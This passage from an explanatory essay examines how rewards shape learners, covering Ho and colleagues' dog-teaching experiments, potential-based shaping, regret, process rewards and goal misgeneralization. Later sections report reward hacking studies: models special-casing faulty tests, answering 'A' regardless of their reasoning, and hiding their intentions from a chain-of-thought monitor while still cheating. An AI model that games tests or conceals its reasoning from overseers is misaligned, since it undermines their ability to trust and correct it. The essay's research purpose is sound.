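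Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it only to avoid retraining. A variation might distinguish them by using invented documents to convince a model that its scores will be recorded but not used to change it. A model that sought high scores only to avoid retraining would then have no reason to seek them.

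### What the view leaves open

Even if the selection view is right about what a reward does, a trainer still has to decide what to reward. Ringer's breeder can't learn from genetics that dogs ought to sit. Turner advises using rewards to build good cognition in the model, but his account of the mechanism doesn't establish which cognition is good. A trainer who accepts that account could also keep assigning accurate verdicts, believing that rewarding correct answers strengthens the processes that produce them.

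Turner himself would sometimes reward things that have no value in themselves. To teach a dog to stand on its hind legs, he would reward it for lifting its front paws slightly off the ground, because this reward helps it learn to stand. Someone who holds the praise view would reward the dog at the same moment and for the same reason. Sorg and colleagues rewarded their simulated bird for novelty for a similar reason.

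Praise works at least partly through how the learner interprets it, including who gave it and what it was for. On the selection view, a reward's effect depends only on the number and on the processes that produced the output. Suppose a model corrects a user about antibiotics for the first time, clumsily but honestly, and the trainer adds a bonus for honesty. The update strengthens whatever produced the correction, which might be attention to the facts or a habit of contradicting users. To favour attention to the facts, the trainer would need to include cases where the user is right and contradicting them gets a low reward.

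The views therefore differ on what happens when only the reason for a reward changes. On the selection view, training produces the same model if the same outputs get the same numbers, unless the reason also appears in the training text.

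## Whether rewards work as messages or as quantities to collect

Suppose a dog owner gives her dog a biscuit for every step it takes towards the house, by which she may mean "yes, that way". A dog that only wants biscuits may discover that it can get more by walking away from the house and approaching it again. The biscuits therefore work well as messages but badly as a quantity to collect. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach.

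They defined two. The *maximizing learner* treats feedback as something to collect. For each action a in each situation s, it estimates all the feedback it can still get:

Q(s, a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback for this action, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback for later actions, assuming the learner chooses those actions as well as possible. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later feedback count for less. The learner picks the action with the highest Q.

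The *inferring learner* assumes that the teacher has a target policy π* in mind, which names the right action in each situation. It treats feedback as evidence about that policy and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × product of P(feedback | situation, action, π*) over all steps so far

In the version that Ho and colleagues used with human teachers, feedback ran from −1 to 1, and feedback of f multiplied the odds that the action was right by e^(2f). A "good dog" worth 0.5 makes the odds 2.7 times higher, a biscuit worth 1 makes them 7.4 times higher, and no response leaves them unchanged. The learner then takes the action most likely to be right, using rewards only as evidence and not trying to collect them.

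People often seem to take rewards as messages. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, describe Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. After he graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing that way and now finds it satisfying. If he had only been collecting praise, he should have stopped when the praise did. A language model also keeps its habits when the rewards end, but this is because the developer has stopped updating its weights, so it doesn't show that the rewards worked as messages.

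### A walk to the house

The two learners behave alike when there is only one choice to make, so Ho and colleagues used a task with several steps. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid, and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The teacher wants the dog to follow the path to the house without entering the garden.

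Suppose a teacher gives +0.5 for each right step, −0.5 for each wrong step and +1 for entering the house. The direct walk earns 2.5. But the dog could also go up, up, right, down into the garden, down again and left. The first three steps are right and the next two are wrong. The last is right because a dog in the garden ought to get back onto the path. This loop earns +1.0 and returns the dog to where it started.

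A maximizing dog that has ten steps will go round the loop once and then walk home, for a total of 3.5. If it has unlimited time and hardly discounts later feedback, it will never go home. The loop is a *positive reward cycle*, meaning that it earns net reward without finishing the task. An inferring dog learns from the same feedback which steps are right, and then takes them.

Every mark in this loop was accurate, as the verdict view asks. The trouble comes from adding the marks up.

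### What the teachers did

In Experiment 1a, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by 24 different dogs, which together took every possible step on the grid. The teachers used a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, no response and praise, to a few treats. They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of feedback to nothing. Of the 39, 25 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and two rounds of praise than be left alone. Ho and colleagues could therefore check whether a loop was worth taking by the teacher's own estimate of what dogs like.

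By that standard, 36 of the 39 teachers produced at least one positive reward cycle. The six-step loop through the garden earned +1.20 on average.

The teachers fell into two large groups and a few small ones. Fifteen mostly rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Eleven of these had mentioned getting to the house when they described the task beforehand, so the group had not simply misunderstood it. They were marking whether a step was permissible, not whether it was the best one, so a dog could get steady praise from them by pacing up and down the path.

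The slider may have mixed incentives, such as biscuits, with messages, such as scoldings. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could use only physical feedback (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and half could use only words. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group. People apparently use even biscuits and shocks to say "right" and "wrong".

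A more serious objection is that teachers may be generous at first and then withdraw the rewards. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed people a dog that improved on a fixed schedule regardless of their feedback. When the dog took the garden loop after two perfect days, it earned +0.67 on average. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the loop earned only +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The drop weakens the result. But teachers still gave clearly positive feedback for the right steps along the way, and a real maximizing learner, unlike this scripted dog, might have found the loop long before its seventh perfect day.

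In Experiment 3a, the dogs did learn from the feedback. Each of 180 people trained one dog for ten "days", and a day ended when the dog reached the house or had taken ten steps. Four types of dog were maximizing learners. They differed in whether they planned ahead with a map of the grid or learned by trial and error, and in how much they expected from steps they hadn't tried. Two types were inferring learners, which started with different beliefs about what the teacher might want.

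All six types learned to keep to the path. The teachers taught the whole task to both inferring types but to none of the maximizing types, which tended to collect praise along the path instead of entering the house. The task was not too hard for the maximizing types, since a simulated teacher taught it to all six types by giving a large reward for reaching the house by the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards.

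The dogs that planned ahead were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the loops. Teachers did not cut their rewards when a dog exploited them, and they gave the planning dogs slightly more than the trial-and-error dogs. The main result also held when the dogs made no random moves, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

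If these teachers had been following the praise view, they would have changed their feedback when they saw the dog pacing up and down. Instead they kept grading each step, so their feedback was closer to a series of verdicts than to incentives chosen for their effects. This is evidence about how people teach, not about whether they teach well. The sessions were also short, and an experienced dog trainer might have noticed the problem sooner.

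Ho and colleagues add that the two uses of feedback can mix. A biscuit probably wouldn't work so naturally as a "yes" if dogs disliked biscuits. On the receiving side, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one.

### Encouragement that creates no loops

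A teacher who wants to encourage a maximizing dog along the way can do so safely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The teacher first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which works like height on a hill. The extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is then

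F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potentials can be any numbers, as long as any state that ends the task has a potential of zero. When γ = 1, each step's extra reward is the change in potential, so the extra rewards along a route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. A loop therefore earns nothing extra. All routes from the start to the house earn the same extra amount, so the extra rewards can't make a worse route look better. When γ is below 1, the discounted extra rewards still add up to an amount that depends only on where the dog starts.

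For the dog, let the potential be −0.5 for each step that remains on the best permitted route to the house. The start has a potential of −2 and the house has 0. Here is the garden loop again, with both kinds of feedback:

| Step | Right or wrong | Mark for the step | Potential after the step | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | right | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Up | right | +0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
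| Right | right | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Down into the garden | wrong | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Down again | wrong | −0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Left onto the path | right | +0.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| **Total** | | **+1.0** | | **0** |

Both columns of feedback reward the same steps and penalize the same steps. They differ only in the size of the penalty for going further down into the garden, which takes the dog from two steps away from the house to five. A flat −0.5 is too small a penalty, because that mistake lets the dog earn praise again for ground it has already covered. A learner that infers what the feedback means could manage with either column, but a learner that maximizes reward needs the sizes to be right as well as the signs.

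Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the trainer knows more about the environment, any added reward that does not come from a potential may make a worse policy come out best. They traced some well-known failures of encouragement in reinforcement learning to rewards of this kind. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, however, does not change which policy is best.

Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that the novelty bonus that helped Sorg and colleagues' forgetful bird was a mistake, even though the bonus did not come from a potential. The theorem is about which policy is best, and the bird was too limited to find that policy.

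### Marks that depend on the learner's progress

People change the mark they give a step as the learner improves, whereas each step so far has had one correct mark. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and the dog behaved that way for two walks. On the third walk every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green tiles but is longer than necessary. The table gives people's feedback on the first step of that walk, on a scale from −50 to 50.

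| How the dog had behaved before | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The trainers of a bad dog approved of the same step that the other trainers disapproved of. Similarly, Sidgwick praised people for doing better than average, and a baseline made the blunt correction about antibiotics more likely early in training and less likely later.

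MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that human feedback is roughly an estimate of the advantage, or how much better an action is than what the learner would normally do. This would explain why trainers reward good actions less as they become routine, and why they reward a mediocre action at first and punish it later. But the proposal doesn't fit every result. A dog that had been "alright" and took the same route again was doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage was zero, yet it got the most negative feedback on average. Perhaps people expect a learner to improve, and treat a lack of improvement as a failure.

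If feedback already measures advantage, a trainer can use it directly in the REINFORCE update, in place of the reward minus a baseline (r − b). MacGlashan and colleagues built the learning method COACH on this idea and compared it with TAMER, an earlier method that treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a fixed reward for the action.

A demonstration with a small wheeled robot showed why it matters whether rewards work as messages or as quantities. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, and then to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one more reward. Under TAMER, the robot then moved forward. The single reward was less than the estimate it had learned from the rapid rewards, so its estimate for staying still fell below its estimate for moving. Under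 COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed this scenario to expose the fault, and one of them was the trainer, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can also behave suboptimally under several kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges.

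Such feedback can mislead a language model's training if developers store it and later treat it as a fixed score. Suppose a developer pools ratings of the dog's step from equal numbers of trainers of bad dogs and good dogs. The average is −0.5 on a scale that runs to 50, so the step looks neutral, although neither group was neutral about it on average. Comparisons between two replies should suffer less from this problem, because the rater judges the replies against each other rather than against the model's past performance.

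### Preferences about decisions

Comparisons raise another difficulty when each option contains several steps. The usual method applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the total reward in each clip, so it assumes that people prefer the clip in which the learner collected more. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. They call this shortfall *regret*. Where chance plays no part, it is

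regret = V*(start) − (rewards collected + V*(end))

where V* is the most that a perfect player could still earn from a given position.

Suppose a game gives −1 for every step until the player reaches a goal ten steps away. In one clip the player takes two steps towards the goal, and in another two steps away from it. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the usual method predicts that people will choose between the clips at random. The regret of the first clip is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, and the regret of the second is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. With that difference in regret, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip, which is surely closer to the truth.

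The general definition of regret removes the effects of luck. Someone who wins the lottery collects a large reward, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision if the odds were bad. Regret is therefore a verdict on the act and not on its outcome, just as we can judge that a careful doctor acted rightly but had bad luck.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. They scored each model on how badly it predicted the choices, so lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, total reward 0.62 and regret 0.57, which roughly correspond to giving people's actual choices a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret did better than total reward, but neither predicted people very well. The people knew the game's rewards, and Knox and colleagues excluded anyone who showed a poor understanding of the game. When they trained players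 from these preferences, regret helped most with small amounts of data, and both methods led to nearly perfect play with large amounts.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual method works even if people judge by regret. The method is meant to estimate rewards, but it learns estimates of each action's advantage relative to optimal play, which is 0 for the best action in any situation and negative for every mistake. If the estimates are exact, treating them as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, and no loop can earn a positive total because no single step can. A trainer would get the same numbers from Ng and colleagues' formula by using V* as the potential.

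The verdict view can avoid the garden loop if each mark measures how far a step falls short of the best one, instead of giving +0.5 for each right step. A learner can then add up the marks without going wrong, and a perfect walk to the house earns zero. The drawback is that the trainer has to know, or estimate, the best the learner could have achieved from every position.

Loops also return when the rewards are estimated. As with scores for single replies, adding the same amount to every step's score doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length. If the scores are too high, some loop may earn a positive total, and a learner that doesn't discount the future will never finish. If they are too low, every loop has a negative total, and the learner will hurry to finish even when continuing would be better.

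In 1,080 runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared a learner that added up the scores with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total score correctly predicted which would do better. Including clips that continue after the game has ended, where every step is worth zero, brought the scores closer to their proper level but did not fully correct them.

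### One reply or many steps

Developers who train chatbots on human preferences have usually treated each reply as a separate decision. The model learns to give the reply with the highest score, without adding up scores across the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this is how one should use an estimated advantage, so the method makes more sense if its scores are not rewards. With a single reply, the maximizing learner and the inferring learner also do the same thing. A high score for the friendly correction about antibiotics leads both to give it. The experiments with dogs are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training on single replies.

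If a trainer added up scores across a conversation, a model could collect more reward by spreading an answer over several replies. Suppose a full answer about antibiotics earns 1.00 and ends the conversation, while giving the same information over three replies earns 0.66 for each. The three-reply version earns more in total, 1.98, even though every score may be a fair verdict on its reply. If the trainer instead scores each reply by how far it falls short of the best one, the full answer earns 0 and the three-reply version earns −1.02.

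The same problem arises for agents, models that take many steps using tools such as search engines and code editors. According to *AgentProcessBench* (2026), developers mostly train agents either by having them imitate successful runs or by reinforcement learning on the final outcome. Rewarding only the outcome gives a model no praise to collect along the way, but it doesn't identify which of fifty steps went wrong. *AgentProcessBench* therefore provides human labels of how effective each step was, to test whether models can judge steps.

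If people label an agent's steps as they labelled the dogs' steps, adding up the labels would be risky. Suppose an agent has to book a flight, and each effective step earns 1 point. A run with three sensible searches and a booking earns 4 points, while a run with twelve sensible searches and no booking earns 12. If a sampled run happened to contain extra searches, the update would make such runs more likely, even if the model didn't understand the scoring or plan to exploit it. How often this happens in practice depends on what the model tries and how the trainer combines the scores.

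*AgentPRM* (2025) describes a reward model for agents that accounts for both a step's *promise*, the probability that it leads to the goal, and the *progress* from one step to the next. Suppose a trainer uses such scores as rewards, and an agent reaches a point where its chance of success is 0.8. If the trainer rewards each step for its promise, the agent can collect 8 points by staying there for ten steps. If the trainer rewards the change in promise instead, the agent gains nothing by staying, or by going back and returning. Over a whole run, the changes add up to the final result (1 for success and 0 for failure) minus the promise at the start, so errors in the estimates along the way cancel out as long as the final result is correct.

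A fixed list of achievements, like the one Ma and colleagues use to give partial credit, also prevents loops, because a model can't get more reward by proving the same thing twice.

Another remedy is to let each label affect only the step it describes. The update then makes steps with good labels more likely without crediting earlier steps for making them possible, so the learner has no reason to walk back for more praise. Ho and colleagues note that such a short-sighted learner can't generalize usefully to future actions. For example, an agent might never learn to make a dull backup that saves the project an hour later. This remedy would also fail with the sixteen teachers who praised every step onto the path, because their labels don't distinguish walking home from walking away. Asking such people which step was best would produce more useful labels than asking whether a step was acceptable.

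## Whether a right answer should be rewarded when the reasoning was wrong

Even a label that correctly picks out the best step doesn't record why the model took it. A model may give a user an honest correction about antibiotics because it attended to the facts or because it habitually contradicts users, and the reply would get the same verdict either way. Moral philosophers have long debated whether people who do the right thing for different reasons deserve the same credit.

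### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even children, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought that the shopkeeper does what duty requires but that his honesty has no *moral worth*, the quality that makes an agent deserve credit for a right act. Cunningham (2021), in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, gives a similar modern example of a shopper who avoids sweatshop goods merely to fit in with ethically conscious friends.

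Philosophers disagree about which motive would earn the shopkeeper credit. On a common reading of Kant, he would have to be honest because honesty is right. Arpaly requires only that he act for the reasons that make honesty right, such as the harm cheating would do to the child. Julia Markovits, whom Fearnley quotes, similarly requires the agent's motivating reasons to coincide with the reasons that morally justify the action. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise if he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he would call his own conduct a sin. People's stated reasons can therefore be worse than the reasons they act on, as well as better.

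These accounts share the idea that doing right must not be an accident. The shopkeeper's interest matches his duty only while cheating would lose him customers. Fearnley argues that the right-reasons theory works better if it appeals to counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in other circumstances. For the shopkeeper, an obvious case is a customer he could overcharge without anyone finding out.

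A model's reasons affect what it will do in new cases, so a trainer can care whether a right answer came from wrong reasoning without deciding whether the model deserves praise.

### Lucky answers

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced the term *moral luck* in 1976 for cases where our judgment of people depends on things outside their control, as with Cushman's two drunk drivers.

When a program checks only final answers, a model's reward depends partly on luck. The model can earn 1 by guessing the right option, or earn 0 after careful work because it miscopied a digit in the last line. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Correctness* that this kind of training doesn't reliably improve reasoning, because flawed reasoning can get the full reward by accident.

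Training adds up the effects of many attempts, so a single lucky reward matters less than it seems to. Suppose a question has four options, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. Half the time the model guesses and is right 25% of the time, and half the time it works the answer out and is right 60% of the time. The expected reward is 0.425. A lucky guess has an advantage (reward minus expected reward) of +0.575, so the update makes guessing more likely. But there are on average three unlucky guesses for every lucky one, each with an advantage of −0.425, so guessing has an average advantage of −0.175. Working the answer out averages +0.175. Training will therefore discourage guessing here, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

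This fails when the model does worse by working out the answer than by guessing. If it gets a harder question right only 10% of the time by working it out, the average reward is +0.075 for guessing and −0.075 for working it out. A trainer who wants the model to learn the method would then have a reason to give easier questions first or to reward partial progress.

Averages also don't help when a bad reason leads to the right answer every time. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fairly for the sake of profit, sets the right price every ordinary day because the honest price is also the profitable one.

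### An accurate reward and the wrong lesson

The agent that learned to run to the right instead of finding the coin was in the shopkeeper's position. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise, so every reward was accurate. In the new levels, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin.

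In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys earned nothing. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had not distinguished colour from shape, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers had wanted the agent to seek lines.

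In CoinRun, changing the levels helped even though the reward stayed the same. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in later tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level. The equivalent for the shopkeeper would be a few customers he could safely cheat. An accurate verdict on how he treats them would reveal a good deal about his motive without anyone having to ask him.

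Knowing which cases to add is difficult. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a way to automate part of the search. Most training aims for a high average reward, and levels with a misplaced coin may be too rare to affect the average much. Minimax-regret training instead tries to minimize the agent's largest expected shortfall from the best possible score, so it prioritizes those levels. The paper proves that an agent can come close to the highest average and still misgeneralize, but that this can't happen under the minimax objective. In simple grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory describes. They can also select only levels that the designers' software can generate.

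An agent's earlier learning also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents had one goal and others had two in succession. They then tested each agent's choices between two objects, using 276 different pairs. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to set the scores.

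Shape tended to influence these agents more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had followed colour in preferring the yellow gem. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change the agent's final preferences. Two agents can therefore get accurate rewards for the same task and learn different things. This supports the praise view's advice to consider the learner as well as the output, at least for small agents in mazes.

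### When the answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced a similar failure in language models. They used GRPO to train models on 1,266 school mathematics problems rewritten as questions with four options. In one version the right answer was always option A, and in the other they shuffled the options. The rewards were correct in both. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

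After training on shuffled options, the model Qwen2.5 1.5B got about 67% of the test questions right and chose A 33% of the time. After training in which A was always right, it got about 26% right, which is roughly what guessing would achieve, and chose A 99% of the time. The habit reached unrelated questions as well. In one prompt with two options, the second model chose a harmful act over honest work in 84% of samples when the harmful act was option A, and never when it was option B. (This was a single prompt, so it doesn't establish much about the model's values.)

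Many of the models still reached the right number in their written reasoning, but then chose a different option, usually A. The table gives the share of test questions on which this happened, as judged by another model. The last column is for models that began with "always A" and then trained for 200 more steps on shuffled options.

| Model | Shuffled options | Always A | Always A, then shuffled |
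|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

The exact rates are uncertain, since a simpler check that only looked for the right number in the reasoning gave 19% instead of 66% for the 3B model. The order of training may also have contributed, because the models first learned to answer with just a letter and only later to reason first. The larger Qwen models mostly did not use the shortcut, perhaps because they could already solve the problems and it would have gained them little.

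Rewarding good reasoning might not have prevented the habit of choosing A. Because A was always the right answer, a model could write a flawless solution, choose A out of habit, and deserve full marks for both the reasoning and the answer. Shuffling the options would have exposed the habit at once.

### Good code from suspicious reasoning

The training cases in these experiments left out the situations that would have exposed the wrong lesson. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that filtering for honest answers could backfire even when the test problems came from the same set as the training problems.

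They used programming tasks in which the model could see the test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a program would have to include a special case for the wrong one, and they counted any such program as a hack. Their procedure had three steps:

1. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and collected its replies. It hacked 28% of the time.
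2. They removed every hack. For each problem they drew ten replies and looked for an honest one, then used a model as judge and inspected the results themselves, which caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.
3. They trained the model on these solutions but deleted the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

After training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems than it had before. When Azarbal and colleagues kept the instruction in place during training, the same kind of honest solutions made hacking less common, as one would expect.

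The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the code. The model mentioned the test cases in its reasoning for half of the 146 solutions, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that one test was wrong in 20%. In one case, while writing a function to return the smallest of three numbers, it noticed that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered adding a condition to get round the problem, and then wrote the correct function. A verdict on the code would be favourable, but training on the whole reply also makes the model more likely to think about getting round tests.

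Some of this reasoning may not have been bad. A careful programmer would also notice a broken test, and ought to mention it. When Azarbal and colleagues looked at ten randomly chosen solutions, they considered two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

The effect also depended on the model, as the same solutions increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. Even in those two, hacking stayed higher than after training with the instruction left in. Plausibly, a model that already reasons about hacking learns mainly from the solutions' honest endings, while one that rarely reasons about hacking learns to do so.

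Azarbal and colleagues also report that their procedure produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. That comparison makes the procedure's effect look larger than it is, because the ordinary training kept the instruction to hack and so may have taught the model to hack mainly when told to. Trainers can use this deliberately in inoculation prompting.

This procedure also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which trainers usually sample replies and update the model on the same prompt. Azarbal and colleagues say the procedure is almost certainly not why leading models hack. They confirmed the effect only in this task and in a multiple-choice version of it.

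Critics proposed training on the code without the reasoning, to show whether the reasoning or something in the honest code caused the rise in hacking. Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable. One result already points towards the reasoning. Models sometimes pick up traits from hidden patterns in text written by a copy of themselves, but GPT-4o-mini's solutions also affected other models.

Turner sees the result as support for his theory that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The experiment shows that training affected what the model went on to do, but it didn't examine the computations inside the model. The update makes the written words more likely by whatever change to the weights achieves this most easily, and that change needn't strengthen the process that first produced them.

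### Rewarding the steps

If rewarding the right answer can teach the wrong reasons, a trainer might reward good reasoning directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts an *outcome reward* for the final answer with a *process reward*, which adds up scores for the separate steps:

R(process) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here T is the number of steps, and each r is the score for one step, given the problem and the steps before it. Suppose a solution has four sound steps and then an arithmetic error. The outcome reward is 0. If a sound step scores 1 and a faulty one scores 0, the process reward is 4, and the trainer can direct the correction at the last step.

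Supervising individual reasoning steps has worked well in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* released a large set of step labels, and the textbook credits it with showing that this kind of supervision can improve reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a 2022 comparison in which training on final answers needed fewer labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning, while supervising the steps substantially reduced reasoning errors.

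*PRIME* (2026) compares a reward for the final answer alone with one that also depends on whether the reasoning is valid, as judged by a large model. These are the accuracies after training:

| Model and test | Answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, average of all tests | 37.12% | 41.70% |
| Qwen3 14B, average of all tests | 43.15% | 47.07% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | 21.04% | 29.64% |
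| Qwen3 14B, AIME 2024 | 28.85% | 37.14% |

Judging the reasoning also improved the answers. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so the larger gains there amount to two or three questions, but the averages rose too. The paper concludes that a model trained on answers alone learns to benefit from lucky guesses. That may be right, but the accuracies don't establish it, because the model that judged the reasoning also gave extra information about which attempts were worth imitating.

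Process rewards usually come from a trained model, so they bring back the risk that a policy will exploit that model's errors, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns. Step scores may also favour fluent reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, according to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper's remedy includes centring the step scores separately for right and wrong attempts. Suppose three wrong attempts get process scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Subtracting their average of 0.7 leaves +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3. The first two attempts still score higher than the third, but the scores now sum to zero, so wrong attempts as a group gain nothing from sounding good. The paper's method raised accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks.

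Ye and colleagues don't use process scores as rewards, because they found that optimizing them directly or adding them to outcome rewards made training unstable. Instead, they use the scores to choose which attempts to train on, keeping right answers with well-supported reasoning and wrong answers with poorly supported reasoning. The table compares this with a reward for the answer alone and with a strict reward that requires both a right answer and sound reasoning.

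| Attempt | Answer only | Both required | Ye and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 1 | 1 | keeps it as a success |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | 1 | 0 | tends to drop it |
| Sound reasoning with a final slip, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | tends to drop it |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | keeps it as a failure |

The filter tends to remove both right answers reached by bad reasoning and wrong answers reached by good reasoning. Similarly, when the model copied a misprinted dose from a good guideline, it was sensible to leave the example out of training. Ye and colleagues report that the filter gives better final answers and better reasoning than strong alternatives, and depends less on an accurate process reward model. Leaving out a lucky right answer therefore seems better than rewarding or penalizing it, provided the trainer can recognize it.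 When nobody can judge the reasoning reliably, rewarding right answers is still reasonable if sound methods succeed more often than unsound ones.

### Reasons given for the grader's benefit

A process reward is still a verdict, but on the reasoning instead of the answer. A step can be valid regardless of why the model wrote it. Suppose the town in Kant's shopkeeper example began paying shopkeepers to explain why honesty matters. Their explanations would improve, but a self-interested shopkeeper would have one more reason to sound principled.

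OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports something like this. Penalizing suspicious reasoning helped at first, but with too much optimization, models learned to hide their intentions while still cheating at a significant rate. The models that Mishra and colleagues trained to choose A show that written reasoning can also be disconnected from the answer when nobody has rewarded the reasoning. Huck Finn illustrates the opposite mistake, because a trainer who judged him by his own account of what he was doing would penalize the impulse that made him help Jim.

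Developers can also try to teach reasons by stating them. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train its Claude models, replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. A model could learn to act on these explanations, or it could learn only to repeat them, as Cunningham's shopper might repeat her friends' opinions. To find out which has happened, a trainer would need cases where a model that acts on the reasons would reply differently from one that only repeats them.

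## Whether treating approval as truth makes models sycophantic

A model can learn to repeat its user's opinions as easily as its developer's. A popular explanation of sycophancy blames the source of the reward:

1. People who rate replies express approval, and they sometimes approve of a reply because it agrees with the user.
2. A reward model trained on their choices gives such replies higher scores, and the developer treats the scores as measures of quality.
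3. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores until a slight preference among raters has become a strong habit in the model.

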